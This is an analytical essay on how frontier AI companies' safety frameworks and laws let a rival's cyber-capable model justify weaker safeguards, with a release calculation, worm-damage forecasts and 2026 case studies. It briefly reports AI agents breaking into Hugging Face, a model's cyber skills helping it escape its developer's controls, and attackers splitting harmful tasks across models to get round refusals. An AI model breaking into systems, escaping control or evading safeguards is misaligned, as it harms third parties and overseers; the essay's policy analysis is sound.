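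The clause also doesn't require the rival to have reached the same capability level. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November 2026, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber was High. Read literally, the clause could let OpenAI weaken safeguards on a Critical model because a rival has a High one, though the first condition ought to prevent this. The clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, whereas OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, mentions only a release. Most attackers can't use an unreleased model, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI would give them capabilities they didn't already have.

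In the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update it before it had a Critical model. On 18 August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time but still linked to the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described stricter reviews. No successor to the 2025 framework seems to have appeared by the start of December, so its conditions apparently still stand.

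### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. Williams and colleagues trace how this exception grew. From October 2024, it applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

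The May 2025 version kept this clause. Unlike OpenAI's clause, it does not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also lets Anthropic act on a forecast, the problem *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had warned about.

Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, also changed Anthropic's commitment to pause. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate chapters for its recommendations to the whole industry and for its own safety roadmap and risk reports, and an appendix for its commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8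 July, still has that appendix.

A rival's progress can therefore affect whether Anthropic stops work, while the 2025 clause dealt with how well Anthropic protects a model. Anthropic would also have to decide what counts as a significant lead. In April, Mythos Preview was about four months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber index, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that lead is significant.

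Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, from September 2025, dropped that sentence but still says that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them. Google may also lower the security around a model that is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. This makes sense for protection against theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when anyone can download a similar one.

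Version 3.0 of Google's framework also covers more than theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that it lets Google justify deployment decisions by marginal risk relative to competitors but gives no method, and marked the company down for this. Deciding who may use a model, and with what safeguards, is harder than protecting it from theft, because easier access may let more people misuse it.

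Meta considers rival models earlier in the process. Under its February 2025 framework, a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Suppose two companies have equal models, and either model would let a criminal group shut down a power grid. If both companies used Meta's test, each could conclude that its model was below the critical threshold because the group could use the other company's model, even though the grid would be no safer.

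Microsoft's framework also considers what a model adds to existing tools, which it says include open-weight models. Under the Google, Meta and Microsoft frameworks, a rival's model can therefore keep a new one below the threshold, and the company never has to announce that it is relaxing its rules. Amazon's cyber threshold refers to "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, which may or may not include other models. Williams and colleagues recorded the wording of all four frameworks in October 2025, and the companies may have changed it since.

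### What the law lets a developer compare

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 6 of its safety chapter commits signatories to protecting their models against theft, but exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A model that only matches the best downloadable model is therefore not exempt. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing comparisons with open models when deciding on security against theft, but find it less clear whether a company may use them to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

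The competitor clauses compare a new model with a rival that has weaker protection, but Appendix 2.2 of the code compares it with a reference model whose risks have already been judged acceptable. The appendix sets out when the new model is "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets EU and Californian law, says that such a model does not need an updated report. European transport regulators have a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art.

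California's law on frontier AI excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline for information is therefore what people can find without AI, which includes a published exploit but not one available only from a rival's chatbot.

OpenAI's document for these laws has no clause about relaxing safeguards because of a rival. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a threshold far lower than that for "severe harm" in the *Preparedness Framework*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model. So even if OpenAI met every condition of its voluntary clause, it would still have to justify relaxing its safeguards under the lower threshold.

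A company that relaxes its safeguards may also find it harder to defend itself in court. Williams and colleagues compare it to one of several asbestos mines that exposed the same worker, when exposure at any two of them was enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable. A developer that had once guarded against a risk could also hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, and courts differ on this.

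### What a developer would have to establish

Williams and colleagues argue that before a company can say lower safeguards would do no harm, it has to establish that the rival model has passed the capability threshold, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The frameworks do not explain how a company would establish any of these.

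Even judging one's own model can be difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. That was cautious, but a developer that is equally unsure about a rival's model and assumes it is dangerous has a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

A rival's protections may be harder still to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and can reach the same level of safety by different methods. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman cited the company's pause in training as an example of the safety decisions it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Their post was reported on 1 December 2026. If OpenAI doesn't know what standards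 its rivals apply, it could hardly "rigorously confirm" that a closed rival's safeguards are weaker, though it could do so for an open-weight model.

The effect on total risk depends on how attackers behave. For misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions that would have to hold, even if the two models are equally capable.

The first condition is that attackers know about the rival model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, since an attacker may choose a famous model over a more capable one. In cyber security, organised criminals probably do know about the rival if it is open-weight, as the Russian-language forum discussions of GLM-5.2 suggest. An amateur may know only the chatbot already on their phone. If the rival is a secret state model, almost no attackers will know about it.

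Attackers must also be able to switch with little expense or effort. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware or a hosting company that doesn't check how customers use its servers, and the attacker has to connect it to tools that the closed product may already include. A gang that attacks hundreds of companies can spread the setup cost across them, and could soon recover it through DeepSeek's low running costs. But the setup could stop someone who wants to attack one former employer. Such people most need a model's help, so weaker safeguards on a well-known product could add real risk even when experts gain nothing from them.

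Finally, having both models must give attackers no advantage over having one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, and there is good reason to agree in the case of cyber attacks, because an attacker can use one model to find vulnerabilities and another to develop exploits. Models also differ in which targets they can break. *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, describes another way to combine models. The attacker splits a harmful job into parts, giving the difficult but innocent-looking ones to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and the openly harmful ones to a weaker model that does not refuse. If the strong model also stops refusing, the attacker can give it the openly harmful parts too.

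These conditions cover people who misuse a model on purpose. They don't cover the danger that a model acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Another company's badly guarded model would not have made that break-in less harmful. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second one like it could double the total risk. The *Preparedness Framework* notes that strong cyber skills could help a model get around OpenAI's controls. A rival's equally capable model is therefore no reason to relax the safeguards that contain a model during testing.

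### Whether one company's restraint still helps

Developers reply that one company's safeguards achieve little once an equally capable model is available without restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI both give versions of this argument in their frameworks. Safeguards also turn away security staff who have ordinary work to do, and they use computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If attackers already have the same ability for free, safeguards may add very little safety to make up for these drawbacks.

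The argument is strongest for an open-weight equal that attackers know about and can run cheaply. Nobody can recall the weights, so attackers will keep access to them. Even then, the argument justifies allowing only the tasks that the open model can do. If GLM-5.3 can exploit a known browser flaw for $20, blocking that task in a closed model protects few people. That doesn't justify letting the closed model help someone move through a company's network, a task at which open-weight models were still well behind.

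A closed rival with weak safeguards is a different case because its developer can repair them. Anthropic put a new classifier on Fable 5 less than three weeks after officials learned of Amazon's bypass. A competitor that had relaxed its own safeguards in the meantime to match Fable 5 would have been left with a weakness that Fable 5 no longer had.

Williams and colleagues worry that these clauses could start a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the race but doesn't prevent it. Suppose most companies' safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and one company's stop 30%. A promise like OpenAI's would let each of the others weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 31%, provided it judged that the total risk would not meaningfully rise.

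The best-known decisions in 2026 were to restrict models, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do if a rival gave away an equal of its best cyber model. OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra largely because of incidents with its own agents, and a rival's weakness does not excuse those. In November it limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers even though anyone could download GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 was not as capable.

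Risk can also build up without any race. If each release may raise the risk by up to 5% over whatever is already available, the increases compound, so ten releases could raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and twenty by 165%. Every company could still truthfully say that its own contribution was small. If the same 5% limit applied to a fixed baseline, a second 5% increase would exceed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially, and calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the one before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the same warning, citing Alaga and Chen, that shifting baselines let the total risk rise undetected.

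Gradual accumulation is the harder of the two objections to answer, because it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith or making a mistake. The severity scores for bypasses have the same weakness, since they also use whatever tools exist at the time as the comparison. A company could keep using the comparison with rivals to decide whether a safeguard still helps, and also publish the total risk relative to a fixed date. Anthropic's 2025 promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk was a step in that direction, but it applied only after the company had lowered its safeguards.

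Altman and Brockman propose common standards that would let developers continue without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. This would remove much of the reason for competitor clauses. InfoCom notes that Altman and Brockman do not say how anyone would enforce the limits in these standards. They also want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories.

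### Whether anyone has used such a clause

Williams and colleagues describe no case in which a company had invoked its clause by October 2025. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, but OpenAI's main statements about Astra and its other cyber models between August and November 2026 contain none and instead announce stricter controls. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not formally use the clause for those models, but it does not rule out its use elsewhere.

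A company can also let rivals' abilities influence its safeguards without invoking a formal rule. Anthropic did so when it decided to let Fable 5 search for flaws that other widely available models can already find. A company with a test like Meta's can compare its model with rivals' models entirely within its decision about whether the model is dangerous, and outsiders would learn of the comparison only if the company published its reasoning.

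## Choosing how to release when the answer is uncertain

A developer usually has to decide how to release a cyber-capable AI model before anyone knows whether attackers already have an equally capable one. Waiting for proof leaves defenders without the model. A simple calculation shows how confident a developer should be that attackers have an equal before releasing the model without restrictions, and which other facts can matter more than that confidence.

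### How sure a developer has to be

Let p be the probability that attackers already have an unrestricted equal. Withholding the AI model counts as zero, so the value of a release is how much better or worse off it leaves society than withholding would. Four quantities determine that value:

- G0 is the gain to defenders from a release if no equal exists.
- G1 is the gain to defenders if an equal does exist.
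- H is the harm a release adds if no equal exists.
- h is the harm a release adds if an equal does exist.

G1 should be larger than G0, because a good defensive tool prevents more damage when attackers have an equal model. h should be smaller than H, because those attackers could do much of the damage even without the release.

A release is worth G0 − H if no equal exists and G1 − h if one does. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives its expected value:

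(1 − p) × (G0 − H) + p × (G1 − h)

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability, p*, above which releasing is better than withholding:

p* = (H − G0) / ((H − G0) + (G1 − h))

H − G0 is what society loses if the developer releases the model and no equal exists, and G1 − h is what society gains if one does. When the loss and the gain are the same size, the developer needs to be 50% sure that an equal exists before releasing. The larger the loss is relative to the gain, the surer the developer has to be. The formula assumes that H exceeds G0 and that G1 exceeds h. If G0 were larger than H, releasing would be right even without an equal, and if h were larger than G1, releasing would be wrong even with one.

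Suppose that H is 100, G0 is 40, G1 is 70 and h is 20. (All the numbers in this calculation are invented.) The loss is 60 and the gain is 50, so p* is 60 / 110, or about 0.55. A developer who thinks an equal is slightly more likely than not should still withhold the model.

If an equal exists but many attackers don't know about it or can't easily use it, a release would give them something they didn't have in practice, so h might be 60 instead of 20. The gain then falls to 10, and p* rises to 60 / 70, or about 0.86. A developer could therefore be 80% sure that an equal exists and still be wrong to release. The three conditions that Williams and colleagues set for relaxing safeguards matter a great deal here because they largely determine h.

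The calculation also goes wrong if p refers to the wrong attackers. Suppose states would cause 30 of the 100 units of harm and criminals the other 70, and a leak proves that a hostile state has an equal. Even if a release then added none of the states' 30 units, it would still add the criminals' 70. With the gain to defenders still at 40, society would lose 30 units overall. A developer who set p to 1 because "an equal exists" would instead calculate a gain of 50.

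### What it is worth to find out

At p = 0.5, releasing the model has an expected value of 0.5 × (−60) + 0.5 × 50 = −5, so the developer should withhold it and get zero. If the developer could find out for certain whether an equal exists, it would release only when one did. It would then gain 50 half the time and zero the other half, for an average of 25. Perfect information is therefore worth 25, and the developer should be willing to accept up to that much expense or delay to get it.

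Real tests are less reliable. In the earlier Bayes's rule example, an available model passed a test on a whole codebase without hints 70% of the time if an equal existed and 5% of the time if none did. Starting from p = 0.5, releasing only after a pass is worth 0.35 × 50 − 0.025 × 60 = 16, so this test is worth almost two-thirds as much as perfect information.

The hinted test in the same example is worth nothing. Models pass it 95% of the time if an equal exists and 80% of the time if none does, so a pass raises p only from 50% to 54.3%. That is just under the break-even point of 54.5%, so the developer would withhold the model whatever the result. Even if a pass had raised p slightly above that point, the test would have been worth very little, because releasing and withholding would have been almost equally good choices.

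### Adding vetted access

Developers can also give selected defenders access to the AI model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. This vetted access gives defenders only part of the possible benefit, but it adds little harm. Suppose it is worth 25 if no equal exists and 43 if one does.

| Choice | No equal exists | An equal exists |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access | 25 | 43 |
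| Full release (h = 20) | −60 | 50 |
| Full release (h = 60) | −60 | 10 |

Vetted access is worth 25 + 18p on average, and full release with h = 20 is worth −60 + 110p. The two are equal when p is 85/92, or about 0.92. So the developer should choose vetted access unless it is at least 92% sure that attackers have an equal. If h is 60, vetted access is better at any value of p.

Having vetted access as an option also makes it less urgent to find out whether an equal exists. At p = 0.5, vetted access has an expected value of 34. A developer who knew the answer would choose vetted access if there were no equal and full release if there were one, for an average of 37.5. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 3.5, down from 25 without the vetted option.

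This depends on vetted access reaching enough defenders. If a programme is so small that its value is only 5 when no equal exists and 15 when one does, full release becomes the better choice above p = 0.65. Admitting more defenders therefore reduces the downside of caution, as long as the extra accounts don't give attackers a way in.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats every release as permanent. That is right for published weights, since nobody can recall the copies, but a company that hosts the model on its own servers can withdraw it. Suppose that gains and harms build up evenly over a year, and that after one month the company learns whether an equal exists and withdraws the model if none does. If there is no equal, release then leaves society about 5 units worse off instead of 60. At p = 0.5, hosted release is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 5 = 22.5, while publishing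 the weights is worth −5. Hosting's advantage is smaller in practice, because attackers keep any exploits they built during the month and the company may take longer to learn whether an equal exists.

Because publishing is permanent, waiting can be better even when p is above the break-even point. At p = 0.6, publishing immediately is worth 6. If the developer could learn the answer by waiting and then publish only if an equal existed, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, less whatever defenders lost through the delay. Waiting is better unless that loss exceeds 24.

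The probability also changes from month to month. If p starts at 0.3 and rises by 5 percentage points a month, it reaches 0.55 after five months but doesn't pass 0.92 until the thirteenth. A developer that can offer vetted access would then have reason to keep the restriction for about a year, while one that can only publish or withhold would publish after five months. As defenders patch their software, the same model also does less harm and finds fewer flaws for them to fix. Developers therefore need to review the decision every few months, and a framework that requires only one assessment before release doesn't provide for that.

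Finally, the developer may profit from a high estimate of p. Suppose a release would bring the company revenue that it values at 20 units and adds to society's gains and losses. Its break-even point then falls to 40 / 110, or about 0.36. Whenever p is between 0.36 and 0.55, the company gains from a release that leaves everyone else worse off. It can raise its estimate without lying, by choosing a lenient reproduction test or counting a model that few attackers can run. A company that sells exclusive access has an incentive to keep its estimate low instead. In either case, someone without a stake in the release should estimate p, or at least choose the tests.

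### Putting numbers on the harm

The most detailed attempt to estimate the harm in dollars is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI. It covers worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves) that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. The report estimates that the two best-known cases, both from 2017, caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) in damage.

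Both attacks relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017. The attacks came within about two months of the leak. The leak is one of the few cases in which an ability that only a top state agency had became available to everyone at once. Halstead and Righetti take it as evidence that the hard part of building such a worm is what they call an elite exploit, which must spread without the victim doing anything, run the attacker's code with high privileges, and work against widely used software.

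Cyber security experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, answered a survey in waves between July 2025 and January 2026. Each wave had only 17 to 21 respondents. They compared a world in which AI improved no further with one in which AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. They were told to assume that the AI models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

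| Forecast for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same chance if AI provides elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage if AI provides elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

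The median expert forecast that the AI ability would add $52 billion a year in expected damage, and the median superforecaster forecast $23 billion. But Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible, because worms of this kind have caused only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. They put more weight on other methods, including a model that multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. This model implies that the AI ability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm.

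Rare disasters explain part of the difference. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026, even without further AI progress. That guess adds between $0.95 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected damage. Nobody has enough experience to tell a one in a thousand chance from a one in ten thousand chance, but choosing one over the other can change the expected damage by billions of dollars.

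The size of a worst case is also hard to estimate. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which stopped it after about seven hours. Halstead and Righetti calculate that if infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, damage would have reached $6 billion after two more hours and $3.9 trillion after 13. They consider the higher figures unrealistic, because victims would have disconnected their machines, and use $150 billion as a rough upper bound.

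Suppose that a release would bring society a net gain of $10 billion if an equal existed (an invented figure). If the net loss without an equal were $1 billion, the break-even probability would be 1 / 11, or 9%. If the loss were $52 billion, it would be 52 / 62, or 84%. Experts could therefore agree on the probability that an equal exists and still disagree about the release because they disagree about the harm.

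The forecasts also don't match H exactly. The instructions included a reminder that open-weight models also help defenders, so respondents may already have subtracted part of G0 from their answers. The forecasts cover only worms, not espionage or ordinary ransomware. Respondents compared a world with the AI ability to one without it, so the survey doesn't estimate h, the harm from releasing a second model when attackers already have the first.

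It is uncertain whether AI models have reached the level in the survey. The median expert expected them to do so in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both sets of dates). Halstead and Righetti now think these forecasts look conservative. They find it hard to rule out that an open-weight version of Mythos would reach that level, although none of the exploits Anthropic has described meets all the survey's criteria. The FreeBSD attack comes close, but too few machines run FreeBSD for it to qualify.

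### Why the experts disagreed about release

The survey also asked how two other policies would change the risk of a $10 billion worm, compared with publishing the weights without safeguards. One was to keep the models on company servers and train them to refuse harmful requests. The other was to give Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters unrestricted access for four months, and then publish the weights. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

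Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough, because defenders have so much software to protect. Some thought that publishing the weights afterwards would cancel much of the benefit. Respondents expected the refusals to stop mainly unskilled attackers, and many worried that a sophisticated group would steal the weights and sell exploits made with them.

Respondents to the question about refusals had to assume that no open-weight model in 2026 was meaningfully better than the best one of August 2024. They were therefore judging the value of safeguards when p was close to zero, at least for open-weight equals. Their answers are fair evidence that safeguards help when attackers have nothing comparable to download, but little evidence about whether to keep the same safeguards after the release of GLM-5.3.

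Halstead and Righetti expect better AI models to increase the risk from worms in the first two weeks to three months after a release, because AI can speed up the writing of exploits and patches more easily than it can get people to install the patches. Defenders may start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, when software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions. The same release could therefore look harmful in a study of damage in the first quarter but beneficial in a study of the following two years.

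Open-weight models also limit how long a restriction can prevent harm. Partly for this reason, Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers setting thresholds for dangerous abilities count harm only over about 6 to 12 months. If an unrestricted release added $2 billion of damage a month (an invented figure) until an equal appeared, H would be $12 billion if the equal were six months away and $4 billion if it were two months away. So even a developer who is certain that no equal exists today needs to estimate when one will appear.

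### Models of cyber attacks in general

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that could cover more kinds of attack. It is meant to let people say, for example, with 90% confidence that a model with a certain benchmark score will cause more than $1 billion in expected damage a year. A company or regulator could then compare the damage estimate with a limit it had already set.

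A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies the method to nine kinds of attack. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If AI raised each of the four by 30%, the expected damage would almost triple (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.86). Treating them as separate factors misses some connections between them, since more profitable attacks would attract more attackers and heavy losses would make victims spend more on defence.

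With the best AI models of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two: espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The decreases may be partly an artefact of how the researchers made their estimates. For all the scenarios, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts. In the two scenarios where risk fell, the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and they often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

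Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They expected AI to increase the risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons over ten times as much. The authors advise against using the exact numbers in decisions for now. This is sensible because replacing the simulated experts with human ones could reverse a release decision.

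These models also leave out how defenders would respond, so they can't supply G0 or G1, and they assume that attackers have access to AI. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), made that assumption explicit by asking experts how likely an attack was to succeed if the attacker already had the model's abilities, through a jailbreak or a copy of the weights. A developer would still have to estimate how many attackers had that access before the release and how many would gain it afterwards.

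### GPT-5.5 and tiered access

None of the developers that released powerful cyber models in 2026 is known to have published a calculation like this, but their choices show roughly what they must have believed.

In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* reports that OpenAI also said it would expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. According to the article, experts expected other models, including open-weight ones, to match Mythos in time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer requests.

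This created several levels of access to much the same ability. The public could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards. Verified defenders could use it for a wider range of security work, though Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* explains that there were still limits on requests likely to cause harm. Only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, for tasks such as testing a network by breaking into it. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasts OpenAI's broad programme with Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos to a few selected companies.

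OpenAI described its aim as "proportional safeguards and access", as quoted in Enterprise AI World, and said it had consulted security officials and companies. That aim doesn't depend on attackers already having an equal model. Wide but vetted access fits uncertainty about whether they had one or soon would. OpenAI would have had little reason to check the identity of people using its most permissive version if it had been sure that attackers already had an equal, and it might have admitted far fewer people, as Anthropic did, if it had been sure that they wouldn't have one for years. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to admit more users.

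Whether an equal existed in May depends partly on whether Mythos Preview counts. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber performed about as well as Mythos on attack benchmarks, but Mythos was itself restricted, so its existence didn't give ordinary criminals that ability or make either model safe to release. By August, GLM-5.3 had outscored GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, although different testers ran the two models. The case for restricting GPT-5.5's help with exploits was therefore much weaker after about four months, at least for the kind of browser flaws in that test.

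### Kimi K3 and the release of the weights

Moonshot AI chose the irreversible option when it published the weights of Kimi K3, shortly after UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in July. TechInformed reports that the institutes had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack other systems. Publishing the weights removed a barrier that was already weak, but it also ended Moonshot's ability to watch users and close accounts.

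The institutes' results gave reasons both for and against publication. Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at building exploits, but it was better at attacking a simulated company network than GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model until then. Attackers could not download a model as good at that task before Moonshot published Kimi K3. The marginal risk was therefore low when measured against the best closed models, but higher when measured against what attackers could already run without anyone watching.

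Moonshot attached a custom licence to the model. Large businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with the company, and products above certain numbers of users or levels of revenue must carry its branding. These terms don't apply to people who use the model internally, and a criminal could ignore them anyway. The model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, is probably a bigger obstacle to misuse. Running it takes expensive hardware, and an attacker without that would have to use a hosting company. The licence could give Moonshot some influence over large hosts, but none over a state or a well-funded gang with its own machines.

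Moonshot seems to have become more cautious afterwards. In October, it said it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This did not affect Kimi K3, which people could still download and modify.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai put GLM-5.3 on its own service in August but held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them improved more than the company intended. Its score on ExploitBench more than doubled. A developer that plans an open release at the start of training may therefore learn only at the end how much harm the release could do.

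This approach used the reversible option before the irreversible one, so during the two weeks Z.ai could still have added safeguards to its service or kept the weights private. But a delay is useful only if the results could change the decision, and Z.ai had announced from the start roughly when it would release the weights. Two weeks also gave defenders very little time. Several respondents to the GovAI survey thought even four months might be too short.

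The delay didn't cover the whole family of models either. While people were still waiting for the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.ai released those of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under a licence that allows almost any use. Anthropic's researchers later got Flash to combine two Chrome flaws into a working exploit for about $20.

When Z.ai decided how to release GLM-5.3, attackers probably had no unrestricted equal at exploit development. Among models that anyone could download, the nearest rival on ExploitBench, Kimi K3, was far behind. GLM-5.3 scored level with the best closed models on CyberGym, which Z.ai could cite as a sign that the release gave attackers little new, but those closed models had safeguards or limited access. Z.ai's choice makes most sense if the company expected an unrestricted equal to appear soon, or thought that the benefits of open weights outweighed the added harm.

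On 17 August, while GLM-5.3's weights were still private, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the model's announcement and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai published the weights anyway, and in September Anthropic's researchers wrote that models like Mythos Preview had arrived. From then on, every other developer had to include GLM-5.3 in its estimate of what attackers already had.

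### GPT-6 Astra and the moving target

OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, came days later. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyber security, the first of its models to reach that level. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

This is compatible with Brockman's warning, although blocking the same abilities in Astra would protect fewer people if GLM-5.3 had already made the threat much worse. Astra had done considerably better than GLM-5.3 in Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks, so OpenAI could reasonably treat p as low for long attacks, where a wrong release would have done serious harm. For a simple exploit that GLM-5.3 could already build, p was close to 1 and a block did less good, though amateurs who couldn't set up an open-weight model might still have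 gained from an easier product.

OpenAI kept the same approach in November, when it offered GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. By then the advantage in long attacks may have been shrinking. In the Vals test that month, an open-weight DeepSeek model came fairly close to OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. Vals didn't test Astra or GPT-6 Cyber, so the result doesn't show that attackers had an equal of either. But it is a reason for OpenAI to repeat the comparison task by task, and to give defenders wider access wherever a freely available model can already do the work.
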